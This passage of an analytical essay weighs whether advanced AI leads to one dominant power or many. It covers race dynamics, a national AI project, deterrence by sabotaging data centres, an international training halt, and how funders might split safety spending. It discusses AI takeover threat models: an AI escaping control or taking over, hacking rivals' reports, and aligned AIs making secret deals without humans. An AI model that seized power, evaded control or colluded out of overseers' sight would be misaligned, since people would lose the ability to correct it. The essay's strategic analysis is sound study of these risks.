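| Lag time | More projects, close together | Fewer projects, one far ahead | Harder to agree never to build power-seeking AI, or to catch one |
| Attack time | Less computing power for everyone | More for the leader | More time to deal with other risks |
| Defence time | Automatic repair of software flaws | Slower repairs for the leader's rivals | Better protection for people too |
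| What AIs believe | Doubt about who is ahead | Certainty that the leader is ahead | Harder to strike bargains |
| Cost of a failed attack | Sanctions and retaliation | Protection for the leader | A failed attack may lead to a longer fight |
| Gain from winning | Bounded goals | Unbounded goals | Fewer power-seeking AIs in the first place |
| Variety | Different designs that gain from trade | Copies of one design | One alignment method may not suit them all |

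Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are least sure about adding projects and variety, because both could make people less safe even while making a singleton less likely. They are more confident about raising the penalty for failure and about leaving AIs unsure of their position. Someone who prefers a singleton would want to reverse these measures, but some of the reversals look much worse than the originals. For example, slowing repairs for a leader's rivals would also expose hospitals and power stations that run the same software.

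The advice to keep the AIs unsure of each other's strength depends on their being unable to bargain. If they can, this uncertainty could cause the fight it was supposed to prevent, since hidden strength is a common reason rivals fail to agree.

### A single national project

The most direct proposal for creating a singleton is for one country to reach superintelligence first. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, recommended racing to build AI as capable as people in every area, through a programme like the Manhattan Project.

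Turchin and colleagues suggest that a project with the best researchers and a lead of several years could be safer, because it would have time to work on safety before anyone caught up. The physicists of the Manhattan Project checked whether a bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, but later nuclear programmes were less careful. The Soviet Union, for example, exploded a bomb over its own troops.

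*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) replies that the assumptions that justify such a race also make it extremely dangerous. A country would need to race only if superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and other states know this. If both are true, a project to build it must get past three dangers in turn.

The first is war, because rivals who expect to lose their nuclear deterrent for good may risk a limited attack on the leader's data centres and chip factories before the AI is ready. In one war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, states that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Better security doesn't remove the problem, because rivals who can't keep pace by spying on the project have more reason to use force.

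A project that avoids war could still lose control of its AI. To beat every army and every other AI at once, a system would probably have to improve extremely fast, which would leave the least time to develop ways of controlling it. If the project did keep control, the few people in charge of the AI could use it for a coup at home. If the project had a 70% chance of avoiding each of these dangers (war, loss of control and a coup), and the three were independent, its chance of avoiding all of them would be about 34%.

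Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states face a trust dilemma, like the two states that preferred peace but feared a first strike. In the paper's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability q can expect 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q) from racing. Holding back is better whenever q is above 1/9, so even poor inspections might give each side enough confidence to hold back.

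The payoffs assume that leaders agree about the dangers. A government that thought control was easy and war unlikely might value winning alone at 12. It would then race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back, much as the booking assistants cheated. Fear could also lead a government to race. Katzke and Futerman imagine a US government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. Racing looks like the smaller risk to that government unless the chance of China building one falls below 10%. Their argument gives a well-informed government a good reason not to race, but it is much weaker as a prediction of what governments will do.

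Even a successful project might not produce the singleton its government wanted. MIRI's *Summary*, which compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI, argues that current methods can't reliably control such systems, so the AIs would end up in power no matter which country won. A national project raises the odds of a singleton if it isn't stopped, but many of the singletons it could produce would be unintended.

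### Deterrence by sabotage

Other states might stop a single power from using AI to become dominant. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which any state that bids for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

The rivals could start by spying. They could then bribe or blackmail an insider to tamper with the training data, or have hackers quietly degrade the training so that the finished AI performs poorly. If that failed, they could openly attack a data centre's cooling system or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb it. Burying the data centre wouldn't help much, because construction would take three to five times as long, the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still get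 in.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already more or less in this position. To make it stable, they want states to say clearly what they would do at each stage, put data centres far from cities and let other states see into them. Just as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their defences against missiles, the powers might have to leave their AI projects open to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues would also keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists.

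Deterrence, if it works, makes a singleton less likely by stopping anyone from getting far enough ahead, and it may also postpone superintelligence. Its main advantage over a treaty is that it doesn't need a long negotiation. But MIRI points out that states would have to notice a project before it became dangerous, and that sabotage could itself lead to war. A company with ordinary commercial motives might also build a system that could escape control, without making any bid for dominance that would alarm a foreign government.

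Much depends on how visible progress is. A new data centre takes months to build, and satellite images can show the construction. If AI systems could improve themselves through better software in existing data centres, rivals might have only days to react, or might bomb something harmless. Katzke and Futerman also rely on visibility. They think states could inspect a superintelligence project without seeing many military secrets, as long as the project doesn't share computers with the armed forces. They accept that inspection would be harder if developers could spread training across many small sites.

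### A joint project

States could also build the dominant AI together. Turchin and colleagues discuss the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's idea of an "AI nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than people and connected to worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would keep the planet under control while people worked out how to build something better. An international project might build it from many separate neural networks and an enormous store of data. Self-improvement would then be difficult, and the system would be too large to escape over the internet.

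A joint project makes a singleton more likely, but that singleton could be better than one produced by a race, because no country would have to fear that a rival's leaders controlled it. With the figures above, a singleton with a 60% chance of going well is as good as a multipolar world.

The objections are serious. According to Turchin and colleagues, Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that making the nanny safe would require solving almost all the problems of making a self-improving AI safe. Setting it up would also require something close to a world government, or force against states that refused to join. The 1946 Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear research under international control, never took effect. Turchin and colleagues suspect that the chance to put AI under such control may already have passed, because so many large companies have their own AI projects. A visible disaster,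 such as an AI-driven computer virus that wrecked infrastructure in many countries, might bring that chance back.

An AI nanny strong enough to stop every other project could also stop the people who tried to replace it, so its project would need an expiry date that someone outside it can enforce.

### An agreement to halt

The most detailed plan for stopping comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban any training that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, and would approve and monitor training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴.

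To enforce the limits, the coalition would have to find the world's AI chips and monitor how people use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading AI chip of 2025, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 at the time. People could still use existing AI models and build specialised systems such as self-driving cars. States that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, and eventually action to disrupt their projects.

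The agreement would also ban some research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is below the level that must be monitored. If this research continued, the coalition would eventually have to monitor home computers.

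A halt has to be global because others would catch up with anyone who stopped alone. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused by itself. They think a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years. They want the halt to last until researchers have a record of solving alignment problems over many years, which could take decades.

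While it lasts, a halt keeps the world roughly as multipolar as it is now. The coalition would have great power over one technology, but it wouldn't be a singleton, because its two main members could still leave. But if the agreement broke down, a singleton might be more likely than if there had never been an agreement. A state that had cheated for years would be ahead of everyone who had obeyed, and because the chips would still exist, it could move quickly once it stopped hiding. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and they accept that this leaves others less time to react.

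Critics also worry that tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which they consider worse. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary halt would hold, because armies want the abilities it would forbid. That criticism applies less to this plan, which is backed by inspections and some force, than to a simple promise to stop.

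Scher and colleagues wrote that the United States and China were not worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to anything like this. There had been some progress by early October 2026. Axios reported in September that the two governments had agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence, with another exchange due by November, though talks about incidents are still far from a limit on training. The same month, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the industry to coordinate its speed, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he agreed. But the Associated Press reported that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

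MIRI proposes a more modest first step for governments that won't agree to halt AI development, which is to build an "off switch", meaning the monitoring, laws and institutions they would need to stop it if they later chose to. They could do this without taking a position on how dangerous AI is. Building it would take years, so starting only after a disaster could be too late.

### How the measures get in each other's way

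Some safety work changes the odds of a singleton without anyone intending it. Secure computers and well-guarded laboratories make it harder for a hostile AI to take over, but they also make it harder for a friendly AI to remove dangerous rivals. Anyone who hopes that one well-aligned system will end the danger should count this as a drawback. Its size depends on how likely the leading AI is to be friendly. If the chance is 20%, strong defences block four bad takeovers for every good one, which seems well worth it. If alignment became reliable, the same defences might mostly protect whatever careless projects remained.

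A laboratory that can't win the race can still make a singleton less likely by catching up, since a shorter lag gives the leader less time to use its advantage. But catching up means less testing, and the leader may test less too when it sees its lead shrinking. In the example at the start, a ten-point fall in the chance of a singleton raised humans' overall chance of doing well from 54% to 56%. If the hurry lowered humans' chance of doing well by three points in both kinds of world, the overall chance would be 53%, below the original 54%.

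Slowing the leader would narrow the gap without that drawback. But Turchin and colleagues note that slowing down takes global cooperation, while a single laboratory can speed up on its own.

Spreading AI widely has a similar problem. If developers publish their models, more people can check them and no one company can easily dominate, but terrorists can download them too. In the same example, if publishing lowered the chance of a singleton from 30% to 20%, but also lowered humans' chance in a multipolar world from 60% to 57%, their overall chance would again be slightly below 54%. Turchin and colleagues also report research by Bostrom and others in which a race between fewer teams was safer. A middle course is to have several strong projects that watch each other, while keeping the most dangerous models from everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend roughly this for states.

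States need to see into each other's data centres for deterrence or a treaty to work, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein want each AI to be unsure whether it is in the lead. An AI considering an attack could learn from inspectors' reports whether it is ahead. Inspectors could keep the details secret and publish only whether each project had obeyed the limits, but an AI able to break into a rival's computers might be able to read the secret reports too.

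The order in which governments act also matters. MIRI thinks the risk of authoritarian lock-in is fairly low if countries build an off switch together while none of them dominates. It expects the risk to be more severe if the halt comes after something like a US national project, because one side would already have the advantage and could decide for everyone else when the halt ended.

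## Four rules for dividing effort, compared on one example

However much a funder spends on changing the odds, some money will be left for preparing people to live with either outcome. There are at least four ways to divide it:

- Follow the fastest route. Find the route that would reach a singleton soonest, and pay only for work that would make that singleton safe.
- Prepare for the likeliest outcome. Decide whether a singleton or a multipolar world is more probable, and spend everything on that one.
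- Split by the odds. If a singleton has a 30% chance, give it 30% of the money.
- Put each unit of effort where it adds most. Compare how far a little more of each kind of work would raise the overall chance of success, given what people are already doing.

Only the rule of putting each unit of effort where it adds most requires an estimate of how much the work would achieve. People who favor following the fastest route think they can skip that estimate because they believe no other work could achieve anything.

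### The argument from the fastest route

Hoffman left safety work out of his framework, so anyone who wants to turn his claim into a rule for funders has to supply the missing steps. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* describes most of them as part of a view it doesn't fully share. The argument has three premises:

1. The first singleton stops any other from forming.
2. Its values never change after it forms.
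3. Safety work that people do after it forms is useless.

Safety work therefore matters only if it improves the singleton that would form soonest and people finish it in time. Beren (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, says that in a world like this alignment is "kind of the only thing that matters".

Hoffman believes that the first singleton would stop any other from forming. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay on how AI could upset the balance between states, takes a similar view. It considers it implausible that several groups would each hold a decisive strategic advantage at different times without using that advantage to entrench themselves. A singleton might still break apart from within, but probably too late to matter to anyone dividing a budget today.

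But the fastest route may fail or go unused, as Cotton-Barratt pointed out to Hoffman. Suppose a laboratory's AI has a 10% chance of taking control in year 3. If it fails, one state has a 30% chance of coming to dominate the world in year 8. If that fails too, a treaty has a 40% chance of uniting the world in year 30. The laboratory then produces the singleton 10% of the time, the state 27% of the time (0.9 × 0.3) and the treaty about 25% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4). The first singleton always shuts out later ones, as the premise requires, but only about one singleton in six comes from the fastest route.

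Whether a singleton's values can change depends on how it forms. A machine that protects its goals might never change them. A dictator can change his mind, or die and leave power to someone else, unless he uses AI to preserve his wishes. A world federation could amend its constitution, and a corrigible AI would accept new values from the people who control it. The premise therefore fits a self-improving AI best, and even then its truth depends partly on whether safety researchers have made the AI corrigible.

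If nobody can change the singleton, safety work done after it forms is useless. But a funder who pays only for work on the fastest route must also believe that earlier work on anything else is useless, and this doesn't follow. If engineers finished secure computers before any singleton existed, those computers might stop the fastest route from succeeding. They would also protect people if no singleton ever formed.

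### Objections to using speed as a guide

A fast route to a singleton may still be an unlikely one. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein found that their condition for a lone winner does not depend on the length of takeoff. Even an extremely fast takeoff could leave several AIs in existence if they all began at about the same time.

A route can also be both fast and likely even though safety work would do little to improve how it turns out. Suppose a singleton has a 60% chance of emerging, but all possible safety work would raise its chance of going well by only one percentage point. That work would raise the overall chance of a good outcome by 0.6 points. Work that raised the chance of success by 20 points in an outcome with only a 10% chance of happening would add 2 points.

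This is a particular worry with the fastest route, because the developers would have to get right a system that nobody has seen yet. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* points out that almost nobody predicted what today's language models would be like. Alignment researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4 without seeing it or its predecessors. The methods that now work fairly well came from several years of trial and error on earlier systems. Some early work may still apply to whatever comes next, but a funder should expect less from each dollar spent on a system that doesn't exist yet.

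A multipolar period may also come first, in which case people would have to survive it before they could live under a singleton. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* predicts that the relative power of states will shift dramatically for a while. It argues that this unstable period can't last long and will end with one power in control, a lasting balance among several, or an existential catastrophe.

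Suppose there is a 20% chance of catastrophe during that period, and a 54% chance that people do well if they get through it. Their overall chance of doing well is then 0.8 × 54%, or about 43%. Cutting the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 15% would raise the overall chance to about 46%, and the cut would help whether one power or many emerged. Agreements that prevent a war between the leading states could do this, but a funder who followed the fastest route wouldn't pay for them.

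Acting on the rule might even increase the danger. If the first developer to build a self-improving AI keeps its lead forever, winning matters as much as safety. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* explains that, on this view, a careful developer should compromise on safety only as much as it must to stay ahead. The essay says this largely seems to be the stated strategy of the leading Western laboratories. But developers can't see how close their rivals are, so they may compromise far more than they need to.

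Governments could respond in the same way. *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, an overview on the blog Cold Takes, raises concerns about efforts to persuade American policymakers that their country must develop powerful AI first. Such efforts could lead to a national project that neglects caution, and other governments might then start their own. The United States might not gain from this, since other countries may find it easier to mobilise huge amounts of public money quickly.

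A funder can pay for alignment research without starting a race, but anyone who defends that spending by saying the first singleton decides everything also gives governments a reason to race.

### The four rules with numbers

The following example is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. A singleton has a probability of 0.3. A funder spends a share x of the budget on singleton-focused measures and the remaining share, y, on multipolar-focused measures. The singleton work raises the chance of success under a singleton by 0.2 × √x. The multipolar work raises the chance of success in a multipolar world by 0.1 × √y. The overall gain is therefore

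0.3 × 0.2√x + 0.7 × 0.1√y = 0.06√x + 0.07√y.

The square roots represent diminishing returns. A quarter of the budget achieves half as much as the whole budget would, because the funder pays for the most promising projects first.

| Rule | Share for a singleton | Share for a multipolar world | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the fastest route | 100% | 0% | 6.0 points |
| Prepare for the likeliest outcome | 0% | 100% | 7.0 points |
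| Split by the odds | 30% | 70% | 9.1 points |
| Put each unit where it adds most | 42% | 58% | 9.2 points |

From a 30/70 split, moving 1% of the budget to singleton work gains about 0.055 of a point under a singleton and loses about 0.042 in a multipolar world, so the move is worth making. Further moves gain less and lose more, until the gain and the loss are equal at 42/58, the best split. Singleton work gets a larger share than the 30% chance of a singleton because it is twice as effective in this example.

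The example favors the fastest route by assuming that the work helps however a singleton forms. If only half of all singletons came from the fastest route, and the work helped only with those, the gain would fall from 6.0 points to 3.0. If the funder's arguments also contributed to a race that lowered the chance of success by three points in every world, the net gain would be zero.

Preparing for the most likely outcome works well when one outcome is very likely. If a singleton had only a 10% chance, putting all effort into a multipolar world would gain 9.0 points, compared with 9.2 for the best possible split. The rule works badly near even odds. Two people who put the chance of a singleton at 49% and 51% hardly disagree, but under this rule the first would put all their effort into a multipolar world and the second would put it all into a singleton.

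Splitting by the odds is almost as good as the best split here, and the funder needs only one estimate to do it. It fails when one kind of work achieves very little. Suppose singleton work raised success by only 0.02 × √x, perhaps because Yudkowsky is right that the known approaches won't work on a first attempt. The best split would then give singleton work less than 1%. Splitting by the odds would gain 6.2 points, compared with 7.0 from spending everything on a multipolar world.

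The case for splitting the budget depends on diminishing returns. If every dollar achieved as much as the one before, the funder should spend everything on work for a multipolar world, because 0.07 is more than 0.06. Some work may have increasing returns. An inspection system that covers half the world's data centres might be nearly useless, since a cheat would use the other half. If neither kind of work achieved anything with less than 60% of the budget, an even split would waste all of it.

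The best split is also sensitive to the chance of a singleton. The best share for singleton work is 42% when that chance is 0.3, but 5% when it is 0.1 and 80% when it is 0.5.

These shares apply to total spending by all funders. Suppose other funders already spend $90 million, $72 million of it on singleton work, and a new funder arrives with $10 million. The new funder should spend all of it on multipolar work, which would bring the totals to $72 million and $28 million, still far from 42/58. If the new funder copied the 42/58 split instead, it would add $4.2 million to singleton work, which already has too much.

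It's hard to say how productive that neglected work would be. Beren thinks people understand fairly little about what a world of many AIs would look like. The first research on it could therefore be unusually valuable, because nobody has found the easy results yet, or it could be wasted on projects that don't help, since we don't know which ones would.

### Work that counts in both worlds

Work for one outcome is surely of some use in the other, which the example has so far left out. Suppose a quarter of singleton work also counts in a multipolar world. The effort that counts there is then y + x/4, and the best share for singleton work rises from 42% to 66%, with a gain of 9.8 points. If half counts, the best share is 100%, with a gain of 10.9 points, even though a multipolar world is still more than twice as likely as a singleton.

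This happens because a dollar spent on singleton work now provides a full dollar's worth of preparation for a singleton and half a dollar's worth for a multipolar world, while a dollar spent on multipolar work helps only in a multipolar world.

Spillover can go the other way too. Automatic repair of software flaws, for example, would help protect people from a misaligned AI as well as protect AIs from each other. If a quarter of multipolar work counted under a singleton and none of the singleton work counted in a multipolar world, the best share for singleton work would fall to 14%.

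| Change to the example | Best share for singleton work | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 42% | 9.2 points |
| Chance of a singleton is 0.1 | 5% | 9.2 points |
| Chance of a singleton is 0.5 | 80% | 11.2 points |
| Singleton work is half as effective | 16% | 7.6 points |
| A quarter of singleton work carries over | 66% | 9.8 points |
| Half of singleton work carries over | 100% | 10.9 points |
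| A quarter of multipolar work carries over | 14% | 10.1 points |
| A quarter of each carries over | 37% | 10.3 points |

Spillover can therefore matter as much as the odds. Two funders who agree on the chance of a singleton could still disagree about whether to spend 14% or 100% of their money on it. People argue far more about how likely a singleton is than about how much of the work carries over, and Taylor only suspected that nearly all of it does.

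The share of singleton work that carries over is very uncertain, but wrongly concentrating the money loses more than wrongly splitting it. A funder who assumes that half carries over will spend everything on singleton work. If none does, the gain is 6.0 points instead of 9.2, a loss of 3.2. A funder who assumes that none carries over will split the money 42/58. If half does, the gain is 10.1 points instead of 10.9, a loss of 0.8.

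A 66/34 split gains about 9.0 points with no spillover and 10.6 if half the singleton work carries over, so in both cases it is within about 0.4 of a point of the best result. Someone who can't tell which case holds could reasonably choose something like it, though it would do much worse if multipolar work carried over instead.

### What to do first

An early deadline mostly affects the order of the work, though people often treat it as a reason to spend more on whatever might arrive early. Suppose a funder with $100 million for the next ten years has decided to spend $42 million on singleton work and $58 million on multipolar work. A singleton could form in year three, while the worst problems of a multipolar world wouldn't arrive until year ten. The funder should spend most of the $42 million in the first three years and most of the $58 million afterwards. The totals would change only if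 the odds or the effects of the work changed.

However, some of the multipolar work can't wait. Suppose it takes eight years to build an inspection body that rival states will accept, because they have to negotiate its powers, train its staff and test its equipment. If people will need it in year ten, the work must start by year two, even though a singleton could form in year three.

If work on the inspection body waits until year three to see whether a singleton forms, the body won't be ready until year eleven, a year late. That leaves people unprotected for a year in the 70% of cases where the world stays multipolar. Starting on time wastes a year's work if a singleton does form in year three, but in the example that happens at most 30% of the time.

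A deadline can change the totals if it leaves too little time to spend the money well. Training enough alignment researchers may take more than three years, so $42 million spent in a hurry might achieve only half as much as it would over ten years. The best share for singleton work could then fall to 16%, and an early deadline would be a reason to spend less on the singleton, contrary to what most people expect.

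### Published priorities

Few people have published a ranking of safety work that bears on this choice. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) contains one of the most detailed. It scores ten fields on how much new work in them would help to prevent AI from causing human extinction or something equally bad, how neglected each field was, and how neglected Critch expected it to be in 2030. The scores are out of ten, and Critch calls them entirely subjective.

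| Field | Simplest situation it applies to | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness in unfamiliar conditions | One AI, no people | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and their decisions) | One AI, no people | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Training many AIs to interact | Many AIs, no people | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Learning a user's preferences | One AI, one person | 1 | 1 | 0 |
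| Avoiding side effects | One AI, one person | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | One AI, one person | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | One AI, one person | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | One AI, many people | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (combining many people's wishes) | One AI, many people | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Many AIs, many people | 8 | 7 | 5 |

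Multiplying helpfulness by neglect gives a crude idea of where extra effort would add most. For 2020, accountability scores highest at 56, followed by interpretability at 48, while learning a user's preferences scores 1. With Critch's forecasts for 2030, accountability falls to 40 and interpretability to 16. Critch doesn't multiply the scores himself, and an 8 may not mean exactly twice as much as a 4. Still, the calculation shows how a field can remain just as important while extra effort on it becomes much less useful.

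Critch thinks safety researchers give too little attention to situations with many AIs, yet he gives a low score to research on training many AIs to interact. He expects companies to use this research mostly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines, which could endanger people. Work that helps AIs trained by different developers to cooperate could prevent destructive conflicts, but it might also help them cooperate without humans. A funder who wants to prepare for a multipolar world therefore can't simply pay for any research that involves many agents.

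About half of Critch's motivation for writing was his concern that aligning one AI with one person isn't enough. One of his arguments is that to be even 55% sure that a million AI operations will all avoid some disaster, you would need to be about 99.99994% sure of each one. A method reliable enough for one careful project could fall far short of that. This is less worrying if people can survive individual failures. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* compares misaligned AIs to criminals, whom a society can contain as long as most of its members cooperate and attacking isn't much easier than defending.

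Critch thinks the most useful thing computer scientists can do is prepare for rules that the public will eventually demand. If meeting a safety requirement would take ten more years of research, companies can tell lawmakers it's impossible. That excuse is harder to use once researchers have published a method. Daniel Filan objected in a comment that many demands for regulation are unjust or ineffective. For example, an established company may support rules that mainly keep new competitors out. Researchers would therefore have to choose which demands to make easier to meet.

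The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed with much of the ranking. He argued that AI systems may end up trying to do things nobody wants, and that this could be very bad if they are much more capable than people. Better alignment would directly reduce that risk by letting developers control what their systems are trying to do. He also saw obvious ways to get from one aligned AI to a society of them. Firms and governments could use aligned AI through their existing procedures. AIs representing individuals could deal with each other in markets and democracies, and AIs could also help people negotiate agreements.

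Critch replied that giving everyone a more powerful assistant doesn't automatically make society healthier, and might only bring a disaster closer. He wants AI systems that fit into society, meaning that outsiders can see what the systems are doing and check that they are beneficial and fair. Without this, people will fight over what the systems are doing. He attributed the largest single part of his estimate of existential risk to problems other than a system being misaligned with its users or creators.

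In the worked example's terms, much of this dispute is about spillover. Christiano expects work on aligning one AI to help a great deal in a world of many, while Critch expects it to help much less. Neither gives a figure. Christiano also denied wanting to stake everything on alignment. He named two other priorities: improving institutions before AI changes what they have to deal with, and making AI better at the tasks most useful for guiding society. He doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do either.

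They also disagreed about whether safety research makes the AI that people use safer. Critch thinks companies release a system as soon as it is reliable enough, so research on reliability mostly brings the release date forward. Christiano finds it more plausible that companies weigh reliability against other qualities such as speed. Suppose a company releases a product when its scores for reliability and speed add up to 15. If research raises reliability from 7 to 9, the company can release the product at a speed of 6 instead of 8, and customers get a more reliable product. If the company always waits for a reliability of 7 instead, customers get the same product sooner. A funder who agrees with Critch should expect little from this kind of research in either world.

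Another consideration, from forum debates about a slow takeoff with many developers, is the "alignment tax", the extra time and resources needed to build a safe system instead of an unsafe one. A project that is far ahead can use part of its lead to do the extra work. If many companies are competing, each of them has to choose to do it. They might all accept 1% more training time, since they also want AI that obeys them and doesn't get them sued. Few would accept a hundred times as much computing power and three extra years of testing. Spillover therefore depends partly on the size of the tax, and reducing the tax for a safe method may help a multipolar world more than inventing a better method that only a leader would have the time and resources to use.

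Some people think a slow takeoff makes alignment less urgent because people will see the problems coming. Others reply that people can study a faulty system for years without learning how to fix it, and that once someone finds a solution, it may take years more for everyone to agree to use it. A ten-year takeoff might not leave enough time for both.

*Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)* puts misaligned AI first and imbalances of power second. Its author finds it very hard to know today which laws or early uses of AI would be good in a radically different future. He is most confident that it would be bad for AI to defeat humanity, and that it would be good if good decision-makers made the key choices. But he finds it hard to tell who they are, since each company that tries to build powerful AI first can say it is doing so to help the world. He suggests trusting those willing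 to risk their own lead to reduce everyone's risk.

This is close to putting each unit of effort where it adds most. The ranking depends on how large the danger is, whether anything can be done about it and whether other people already take it seriously enough, not on which route to a singleton is fastest. Misaligned AI could also end badly for people whether there is one dominant power or many, so putting it first doesn't require assuming that a singleton will form.

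### Signs that should change the split

A funder will have to revise the split as evidence arrives. It helps to know which number each new piece of evidence affects.

| Sign | What it affects | Where to move effort |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability doubles in much less time than the leader's lead | Odds | Towards a singleton |
| Each improvement needs a much larger investment than the last | Odds | Towards a multipolar world |
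| Defenders repair software faster than AIs can break into it | Odds | Towards a multipolar world |
| One alignment method keeps working through several large jumps in ability | Effect of the work | Towards that method |
| Safe methods become cheap enough for most developers to use | Spillover | Towards those methods |
| Well-aligned AIs still make secret deals with each other | Spillover | Towards multipolar work |
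| Other funders put a lot of money into one kind of work | Neglect | Towards the other kind |

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* gives mixed evidence on whether each improvement in AI takes more resources than the last. To keep reducing a model's errors by the same amount, developers have to keep doubling the resources they use for training. Better algorithms have brought fairly steady progress, but the number of people working on them has probably grown exponentially. Moore's law, the long exponential rise in the power of computer chips, is evidence against this pattern, because spending and staff at chip companies apparently didn't rise exponentially throughout that time. A clear sign of change would be progress that sped up while the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed about the same.

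A close race between AI companies is much weaker evidence for a world of many AIs than it seems. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* observes that most people expected a singleton when OpenAI was years ahead, and that more of them expect many AIs now that several companies are level. But people who believe the winner takes everything will race hard, so you would also expect a close race if a singleton were coming.

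The signs of a singleton may also come too late, since a laboratory could hide a sudden speed-up until it had won. A funder who waited for proof might have no time left to spend the money, and alignment researchers and treaty experts can't learn each other's fields in a month. It would be safer to decide in advance how much effort to shift in response to weaker evidence, and to keep enough people working on each outcome that either group could grow quickly.
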